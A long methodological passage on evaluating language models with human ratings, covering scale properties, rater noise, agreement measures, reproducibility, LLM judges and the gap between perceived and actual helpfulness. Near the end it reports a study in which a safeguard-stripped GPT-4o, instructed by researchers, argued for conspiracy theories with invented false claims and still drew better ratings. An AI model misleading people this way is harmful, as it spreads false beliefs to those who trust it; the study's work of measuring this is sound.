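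In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, where numbers give only an order, from interval scales, where equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. On his strict view, researchers shouldn't average ordinal scores, because an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Five-point ratings are ordinal unless somebody shows that the steps are equal, which evaluators of language models rarely try to do.

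Defenders of averaging argue that it usually works well enough, and the threshold model partly supports them. When the cuts are evenly spaced and answers are near the middle of the scale, average scores track quality closely. Noise even helps, because without it every rater would give an answer of quality 3.3 a 3. With noise of 0.7, enough raters give it a 4 to bring its average to 3.30. The median doesn't assume equal steps between scores, but it loses this detail. Two models can both have a median of 4 even if one gets 5s for 45% of its answers and the other for only 5%.

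Critics can reply that real answers often aren't near the middle. Suppose that impressions of model A's answers average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while impressions of model B's average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the same evenly spaced cuts, A's average score is 4.41 and B's is 4.72. A scores lower because its best answers can't get more than the top score, while its worst answers still pull its average down. The averages would mislead readers about which model made the better impression overall, though B might still be the better product, since people often want a model they can depend on.

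Much of the dispute disappears when one model is ahead at every point on the scale. If A gets a larger share of 5s than B, a larger share of scores of 4 or more, and so on down, then A has the higher average however the scores are spaced, as long as higher scores are worth more. The spacing can change which model has the higher average when the distributions cross, as they do when B gets both more 5s and more 2s. Publishing the share of answers at each score takes little effort and lets readers check whether the distributions cross.

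Researchers can also fit an ordered probit model, which estimates the cutoffs between scores from the data, so they don't have to assume that the scores are evenly spaced. They do need enough scores in each category and have to assume a shape for the noise. When two models are both in the middle of the scale, the probit model will often rank them the same way as a simple average.

### Asking twice, and asking someone else

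The most direct way to reduce a rater's inconsistency is to ask the same question again. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009), in *Rate It Again*, had people re-rate items to clean up recommender data, and found that recommendations became much more accurate. Re-rating everything is impractical, so they also studied the effect of re-rating only some items.

One of their rules, as Elangovan and colleagues describe it, is to keep a person's ratings of an item only if they are close together, and then use the mildest, which is unlikely to change what the system recommends. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that evaluators of language models could borrow such methods, but this rule seems a poor fit for measuring quality because it makes good models look more ordinary. In the threshold model, an answer of quality 5 averages 4.75, but only 4.55 if researchers always use the milder of two scores,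 while an answer of quality 3 stays at 3. Discarding ratings that are far apart also removes the most ambiguous answers, which may be the ones that most need attention.

A recommender that predicts ratings more accurately isn't always a better system. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* argues that research in this field concentrates too much on accuracy in offline tests, when a recommender should give people a satisfying personal experience.

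Jasberg and Sizov change how they count errors instead of changing the ratings. They ignore any gap between prediction and rating that falls within the person's normal range of variation. In their simulations, this made it easier to tell systems apart. But researchers need to know each person's range, which again means asking people several times.

For a fixed budget, a second rater usually improves an average more than a second score from the same one. Suppose raters' typical scores for an answer differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each rater's own inconsistency is 0.7. Asking one person twice gives an average with noise of

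√(0.5² + 0.7²/2) ≈ 0.70.

Asking two people once gives

√((0.5² + 0.7²)/2) ≈ 0.61,

because it averages out both kinds of variation. Repeat ratings are more useful for finding out how noisy the raters are, and researchers can do that by repeating a small sample of items after a week or two.

Neither approach reduces a bias that raters share. In the earlier example, a 1.5-point bonus for style put a polished false answer half a point ahead of a plain, correct one. That lead stays the same whether researchers ask the same raters again or find new ones.

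### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Per-rater standardisation deals with people who use different parts of the scale. It replaces each score with

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation.

Suppose a harsh rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a generous rater averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A 3 from the harsh rater and a 5 from the generous rater both become +1, because each is one standard deviation above that rater's average.

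To standardise each rater's scores, researchers need a fair number of scores from each rater and must assume that all raters saw answers of roughly equal quality. If one rater happened to get the best answers, standardisation will lower their deservedly high scores as if they came from leniency. Random assignment makes this less likely. Standardised scores also don't show whether a model is good enough to use, since a batch of only dangerous answers would still average zero.

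A model of rater severity can handle uneven assignments better, because it estimates the quality of the answers and the harshness of the raters together. It extends the threshold model to

P(rater j gives answer i a score of at least k) = Φ((q_i − s_j − c_k)/σ),

where q_i is the answer's quality, s_j is the rater's severity and c_k is the cut that an impression must exceed to earn a score of k. When two raters score the same answers, the difference between their scores shows who is harsher, and the model can use this to adjust their scores for answers that only one of them saw. This works only if enough ratings overlap. If one group of raters scores only model A and another group scores only model B, no calculation can tell a better model from a more lenient group.

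Standardisation and severity models both correct for differences between raters, so neither detects a bias that all raters share. If everyone adds 1.5 points for polish, subtracting each person's average leaves the polished answer just as far ahead of the plain one. A severity model will estimate the quality of the polished but false answer as 4.5 instead of 3 and still fit the scores well, because a bonus that everyone gives looks the same in the scores as higher quality.

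### Sliders and direct choices

A continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, lets raters report an impression of 3.4 without rounding it to 3. Rounding matters less than the noise, though. In the threshold model, scores for an answer of quality 3 have a standard deviation of 0.76, and the rater's uncertainty alone would produce 0.70. Removing the rounding would let a researcher reach the same precision with about 14% fewer ratings. This would be worthwhile if raters used the slider in the same way, but they may struggle to agree on what separates a 63 from a 66. A slider also still has a maximum score, and raters still give a false answer extra points for polish.

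In pairwise choice, raters choose between two texts instead of scoring them. Elangovan and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Anja Belz and Eric Kow as evidence that people are more consistent this way. This makes sense because a rater who is harsh or in a bad mood judges both texts in that state, so much of what makes a score unreliable cancels out.

But a higher rate of repeated answers doesn't prove that choices carry more information. Under the threshold model, a rater comparing answers of quality 4 and 3 picks the better one with probability

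Φ(1 / (0.7 × √2)) ≈ 84%,

and makes the same choice twice 74% of the time. The chance of giving one answer the same score twice was only about 37%. The difference is mostly due to having two options instead of five.

A fairer test is how often each method puts the two answers in the right order. When the rater scores them separately, the better answer scores higher 69% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and the worse answer scores higher 7% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives the right order 81% of the time, compared with 84% for a direct choice. With equal noise, choosing directly is only slightly better. Its main advantage must come from reducing the noise, and the size of that reduction probably varies between tasks.

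Choices become very unreliable when the answers are close. With a quality gap of half a point, the model predicts that a rater will make the same choice twice 57% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that people may say one answer is marginally better when they have no strong opinion. Letting raters mark a tie avoids forcing such choices, but researchers have to decide how to count ties. Throwing out slight preferences, as the memory study did, gives less noisy data but leaves out the cases where models are hardest to tell apart.

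Choosing between two answers reveals less about each one than scoring it does. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two bad pieces of medical advice casts the same vote as one who picks the better of two excellent ones. Ten models also form 45 pairs to compare, although the Bradley-Terry model can estimate some missing comparisons from the others.

Showing raters the two answers side by side doesn't remove the bonus for style either. They still favor the polished false answer by half a point on average, so it wins about 69% of individual votes.

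## What agreement between raters shows and does not show

Most studies ask each rater for a verdict only once, so they can't measure how consistent each rater is. More often, researchers have several people judge the same answers and report inter-rater agreement, which is how often those people give the same verdict. Raters can agree on a wrong verdict, so high agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right. The reported figure also depends heavily on the formula the researchers choose.

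### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label, is the simplest measure, but raters can agree by chance. Two people who each mark a random 95% of answers correct, without reading any, will give the same label about 90% of the time.

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes several measures that correct for chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

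κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To work out P_e, kappa assumes that each rater hands out labels at random, but at that rater's usual rates.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement, P_e, differently. With two labels, "correct" and "wrong", P_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters mark correct. This is close to zero when nearly every item gets the same label, which is when kappa's P_e is highest.

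Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagree, and D_e how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the labels.

Suppose two raters check 100 answers. Both mark the same 90 correct. Each marks five answers wrong, but never the same five. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

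For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89.

The table compares this case with one in which the raters agree just as often but use both labels equally.

| Both say correct | Both say wrong | Raters differ | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

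The low kappa in the first row, which statisticians call a paradox, is informative if the raters' job is to find wrong answers. Each rater marked five answers wrong, and they agreed on none of them. Two people who each picked five answers at random would also have no pick in common 77% of the time. AC1 is high because the raters usually give the same label. Kappa is also unstable here. If the raters had still marked five answers wrong each but agreed on one, it would have risen to 0.16. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with any of these figures.

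Cohen's kappa suits two raters who have labelled all the same items, with no label very rare. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 3 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Gwet's AC1 is useful alongside kappa when one label dominates. Percentage agreement is worth reporting in every case because readers can understand it without knowing a formula.

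### Raters can agree and be wrong

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 are wrong and clumsy, and 20 are wrong but polished. If both raters accept all the right answers and the polished wrong ones, and reject the clumsy ones, their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, yet they have accepted half of the wrong answers. None of the four measures can reveal this shared bias.

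James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. If raters who are short of time all rely on the same shortcut, they will often reach the same verdict.

Raters can agree with one another even when their scores lack validity, meaning that the scores don't measure what the researchers intended. SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems, contains an example. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that one crowdworker's scores typically had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers' scores, but the correlation between the crowdworkers' average and the experts' average was between 0.01 and 0.07.

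The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts in their first round of scoring. Choosing the panel with the higher agreement would have meant choosing the crowdworkers, whose scores were useless for comparing the systems. Differences between systems explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts.

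In a second round, the experts could see one another's first scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. It may have risen because they noticed things they had missed, or because they deferred to colleagues.

Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and couldn't identify why the panels differed. A halo effect doesn't explain the difference, since the crowdworkers' overall scores hardly correlated with the experts' either. A clerical mistake would fit the figures. If the crowdworkers' scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their scores would vary by article but not by system. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

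### When disagreement is worth keeping

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. One reader enjoys a joke in an answer and another finds it out of place, or a question has two sensible readings and each rater picks a different one. Researchers call such differences label variation. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 paper by Amidei and co-authors for the point that this variation lowers alpha, so alpha for subjective qualities can fall below the usual minimum for acceptable agreement.

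In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to explain their labels, so that mistakes could be separated from legitimate disagreement. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, the annotators decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

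By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or about 15%. Much of the variation remained after the check, with the average number of different labels per pair of sentences falling from about 1.8 to 1.5 and alpha rising from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but some of that rise is automatic, because the rule removes unpopular labels. The researchers drew the pairs from a set already known for disagreement, so ordinary items would probably vary less.

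Even when annotators give reasons for their labels, it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. One item paired a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with a second statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the second statement true, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and later withdrew the label. Another called it false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but also changed their mind, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

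The main argument for keeping disagreement is that an average can hide it completely. If three people give an answer 1 out of 5 and three give it 5, the average is 3, a score nobody gave. A developer who sees only the average will think the answer is mediocre rather than divisive. Averaging can also let the majority outvote a group with a different but legitimate view. James cites research that found large differences between countries in what people label as hate speech, and recommends reporting the distribution of labels as well as an agreement coefficient.

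This argument is weaker for questions of fact. If half the raters say a dose of a drug is safe and half say it is dangerous, someone needs to find out who is right. The split is still worth recording because it shows which answers need checking.

Recording disagreement also takes more raters per item than most studies have. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), so a study with three raters per item would often record no disagreement.

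### Would a new group of raters reach the same conclusion?

Repeating a whole study with new people is a harder test than measuring agreement within it. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that this is rarely possible. They examined 116 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that just 5% gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the human evaluation. With help from the papers' authors, the figure rose to about 20%.

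In a random sample of 20 more papers, the figure was also 5%, or one paper. These papers described 26 experiments. Only 14 of the descriptions made clear how many people took part, and only three made clear whether the raters received instructions or worked examples.

Belz and colleagues also looked at the repeats that other researchers had managed to run. Scores in the repeats usually correlated positively with the original scores, but no repeat ranked all the systems in the original order on every criterion.

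Some original results may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the raters' judgement. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report flaws in every experiment they had selected for a coordinated set of repeats. The flaws included ad hoc exclusions of participants, mistakes in the published numbers, and coding errors such as loading the wrong systems' outputs.

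More recent results from the same project, ReproHum, are better. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 evaluations that other laboratories have repeated once or twice. It measures reproducibility mainly by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. By the paper's rough cut-offs, reproducibility was good for eight evaluations (a coefficient of up to about 10), medium for 13 (up to about 30) and poor for five. These evaluations were probably easier to repeat than most, because the original authors had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information.

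Scores can change a lot while the ranking stays the same. In one evaluation of questions and answers for children's stories, three systems scored 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 for readability in the original study, and 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38 in the repeat. The new raters gave every system a lower score but ranked the three in the same order.

A check of factual accuracy went much worse. In the original study and in the repeat, two raters read definitions of scientific terms written by three systems and said whether each contained an error. They could look things up online. Belz and colleagues (2025) report the share of definitions in which both raters found an error and the share in which at least one did. Each pair disagreed on the difference between these two shares and agreed on the rest.

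| System | Both raters found an error: original | Both found an error: repeat | Raters agreed: original | Raters agreed: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 78% | 79% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 81% | 73% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 81% | 76% |

The first pair of raters found four times as many errors in DExperts's definitions as in SVM's, while the second pair found slightly fewer in DExperts's. The raters within each pair agreed about equally often. Agreement of 75% or 80% within one study did not rule out the opposite conclusion in the next.

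Attempts to repeat individual studies have had mixed results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had people rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how much they covered, and the results supported the original conclusions. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), which repeated a fluency evaluation, concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings to compare the systems meaningfully and that its task may have been ambiguous.

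Across the 26 evaluations, those with more raters and fewer possible answers tended to be more reproducible. The worst result, a coefficient of about 150, came from asking two people to count redundancies. But the coefficient divides by the mean, so it exaggerates differences when the thing counted is rare. For example, a change from one redundancy per ten texts to two is a 100% increase.

### Validating LLM judges against people

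Developers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. They often consider it good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The automated grader for GDPval came close to this standard, agreeing with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

Elangovan and colleagues show in *Beyond correlation* that this comparison can be misleading when people are unsure. In one test, they had Claude 3 Sonnet label pairs of sentences from MNLI, a collection in which each pair has labels from five people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators did the same task.

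| Sentence pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between the majority of people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of pairs) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. But when all five people gave the same label, the model gave a different one 11% of the time. Its good overall result comes from the pairs people disagreed on, partly because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label and so easier to match.

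Disputed items also make a judge's mistakes harder to see. Suppose that 20% of the items in a two-label task are clear, and that everyone labels the rest by tossing a coin. Two people who always get the clear items right will agree 60% of the time. A judge that gets a tenth of the clear items wrong will agree with either of them 58% of the time, so a gap of ten percentage points on the clear items shrinks to two across all items.

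Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items on which people were more and less certain. This is sensible, but the 1.00 in the table is an unfair standard for the model. The researchers selected those pairs because all five people had agreed on them, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. A fairer test would compare the model with people whose labels were not used to select the pairs.

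For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of scores. Their measure groups items by the median human score and calculates how far the distribution of the judge's scores in each group differs from that of the human scores. In SummEval, for example, a Mistral model almost never gave 5 for coherence, although the median expert score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' was moderate and didn't reveal this difference. A judge can match the overall spread while giving high scores to the wrong items, so Elangovan and colleagues suggest using the measure alongside the usual coefficients.

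The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose, gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model can replace human raters. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the others. The model beats that person if

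ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

by a statistically significant margin. Here ρ_model is the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, ρ_person is the reverse, and ε is an allowance for the extra cost of human work. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one passed with some form of prompt. But trying several models and prompts makes a lucky pass more likely, so it would be wise to retest the winner on new items. The allowance, ε, also lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. With ε at 0.1 and enough items, a model that scores 0.80 can count as beating a person who scores 0.85.

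More seriously, the test rewards agreement with other raters, whether or not they are right. If two of three raters accept an error in a polished answer, a model that also accepts it will agree with them more than the rater who caught it does.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people used a 0–100 scale to score 300 short answers by GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Two small LLM judges scored the same answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers exactly the same score each time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average.

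Inconsistent raters can't explain this result. Even a perfect judge can be expected to reach a correlation of only √R with the average human score, where R is that score's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. In Tiwari's study R was 0.996, so the limit was 0.998. But human agreement this high is unusual for open-ended answers. Perhaps the raters agreed because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad. Tiwari also doesn't say how the raters were recruited.

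At the other extreme, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, had two researchers rank AI-generated research proposals on ten topics. When Ma and colleagues compared their own system with three others on five criteria, the two researchers gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time. Two LLM judges matched the researchers' verdicts 63.7% and 65.0% of the time. These higher figures do not show that the models were better judges than the people. The researchers picked opposite winners in only about 10% of comparisons. In 46.0%, one called a tie and the other chose a winner, so their low agreement mostly reflects different ideas of when a difference is large enough to matter.

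An LLM judge's correlation with human ratings also depends on who gave the ratings. Narayanan tested an LLM judge on both SummEval panels. Its correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Using a model 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. Adjusting for noise in the crowdworkers' ratings barely changes this. The reliability of their average was about 0.83, which limits the possible correlation to 0.91, and 0.04 divided by 0.91 is still only 0.04.

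Belz and colleagues (2025) have begun to use LLM judges to help decide which of two conflicting human studies to believe. When they had language models repeat the check of scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25% of SVM's definitions, 35% of GeDi's and 85% of DExperts's, which ranks the systems in the same order as the original study. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original is more likely to be close to the truth. That is plausible, but models can share a bias just as raters can. Checking a sample of the definitions against textbooks would provide better evidence than collecting more judgments.

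## When people like an answer that does not help them

Raters can agree with one another, and repeat their scores months later, and still prefer the option that helps them less. Software designers encountered this problem long before chatbots. *Performance vs. Preference* (Bailey, 1993) reported a case in which, as Elangovan and colleagues retell it, people preferred a two-level menu for sorting categories, although they worked much faster and made fewer errors with a single-level one. *Time Stress Effects on Two Menu Selection Systems* (1987) had also found that inexperienced users were faster and made fewer errors with a broad, shallow menu than with a narrow, deep one.

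A preference between menus is a perception measure because it depends on how good the menus seemed. Performance measures, such as time taken and errors made, depend on what people could do with them. Bailey complained that designers often tested a system by asking users whether they liked it, and that users tended to ignore performance when they answered. He advised designers to treat perception and performance separately and improve one or the other, because they rarely had time for both.

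Scores, votes and credibility ratings all measure how people perceive a chatbot. To find out whether they predict performance, researchers need to measure perception and performance in the same study.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

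The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Before the study, they expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning experts.

The developers recorded their own working times, so they probably knew how long each task had taken. They misjudged how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it, which they never saw because they did each task only once. The researchers could estimate this by comparing the two randomly chosen sets of tasks. Someone who rates an AI tool as helpful has to guess.

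The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

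METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Developers still report gains much larger than these. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast and, depending on the wording of the question, raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the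 lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a different design, in which everyone had up to eight hours to make the same script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so this design should put off fewer volunteers. But it compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

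### The coding assistant that people liked least

In *The RealHumanEval*, an older study by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), programmers' ratings ranked the models in a different order than their working times did. The 243 programmers, most of them students, spent 35 minutes on short coding tasks, each with help from one of seven models or from none. Some models suggested code as people typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. Programmers without help spent 400 seconds per task on average.

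| Model | Change in time per task | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | Share of typing suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 5.1 | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 3.3 | 5% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 4.2 | 9% |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people about a minute per task, yet they rated it below CodeLlama-7b, which saved them no time. They complained that its suggestions were often irrelevant to their code and sometimes in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as GPT-3.5's. Raters will remember that wait, but they have no way to notice that the model saved them a minute.

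The evidence for this mismatch is modest. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so the ratings weren't useless. It was also the only model that saved people a statistically significant amount of time, and no model helped them complete significantly more tasks. The comparison between the two CodeLlama models is a little firmer, because people using the chat version of the larger one finished tasks 23% faster (confidence interval 3% to 39%).

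Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether the code that people accepted was still in their program up to a minute later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, so survival rates matched the time savings better than acceptance rates did. Software can record survival as easily as acceptance.

### Good medical advice that people could not use

Even fair ratings of a model's answers can fail to predict how well people will do with the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Doctors had set the correct answers. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama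 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned. These checks show where the right answers were lost.

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
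| The model answers alone, with the full description | 91% to 99% |
| The model mentions it while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant names it in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and the person added more later in only seven of these. The second loss occurred because people didn't pick out the relevant suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

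The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was about as good at choosing the level of care. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models because an answer needed only one relevant condition to be correct. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues collected these data in autumn 2024, and current models may do better, for example by asking about missing symptoms. But the study shows why a doctor's high rating of a chatbot's written answer, as in Ayers and colleagues' comparison, isn't enough to show that patients will make better decisions. The doctor rates an answer to a complete question and knows which part of the answer matters.

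### More confident and less often right

Confidence is another measure of perception, and bad advice can move it in the opposite direction from performance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

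In the three experiments that measured correctness, people who weren't paid for accuracy answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The first also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of its participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Average confidence |
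|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

Without AI, people's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, their confidence was two and a half times as high when they weren't paid for accuracy and nearly twice as high when they were, while the share of correct answers fell. They answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced correct answers that some of them would have reached alone, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

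The payment rule shows what this overconfidence costs. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

so answering is worthwhile only when p is above 0.5. At a confidence of 73.5%, answering looks like a good bet. But in the paid group with AI, 17% of responses were correct and about 81% were wrong, which works out at a loss of 38 cents over six questions. The paid group without AI would have lost only about 8 cents.

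Paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the last two experiments, which reminded people of the payment before every question. The payment made no difference to people without AI, so it probably made people warier of the advice rather than better informed. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those paid for accuracy asked for it less often. Even so, they got only about half as many questions right as people without AI.

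The experiments can't show how people treat advice that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to such models has some reason to be confident. Still, an evaluation that asked these participants how sure they felt would have made the harmful advice look very helpful.

### A misleading model with better ratings

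In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed.

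| Measure | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the information was new (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of the arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial (−2) or collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Share of checked claims that were clearly false | 26.5% | 11.8% |

People gave the less truthful model better ratings on all three questions. Their ratings for new information may even have been correct, because evidence the model had just invented would be new to everyone. An evaluator who treats "informative" as a sign of quality would therefore reward the model for making things up. Participants also already found the theories partly credible, so the model that argued against a theory had to challenge their beliefs, while the other could agree with them.

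The ratings followed the same pattern in the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o. However, in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the model that argued against the theories got the better ratings. This conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion, so the direction of the comparison may be a mistake.

Measures other than ratings were less favourable to the misleading model. In the first experiment, it raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points out of 100, while the model that argued against them lowered belief by 12.1, and the difference in size wasn't significant. In the fourth, which used newer models, people also wrote mock social media posts. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by at most about nine points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for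 it.

### What a rating can answer

Readers are the best judges of whether an answer's tone is kind, whether it feels clear, and whether they enjoy it more than another answer. Ratings and pairwise preferences suit these questions, subject to the noise and biases that affect any score. They are much weaker evidence when the judgment depends on something the rater can't observe, such as the correct diagnosis or how long a job would have taken without help. Those questions need a task with a measurable outcome.

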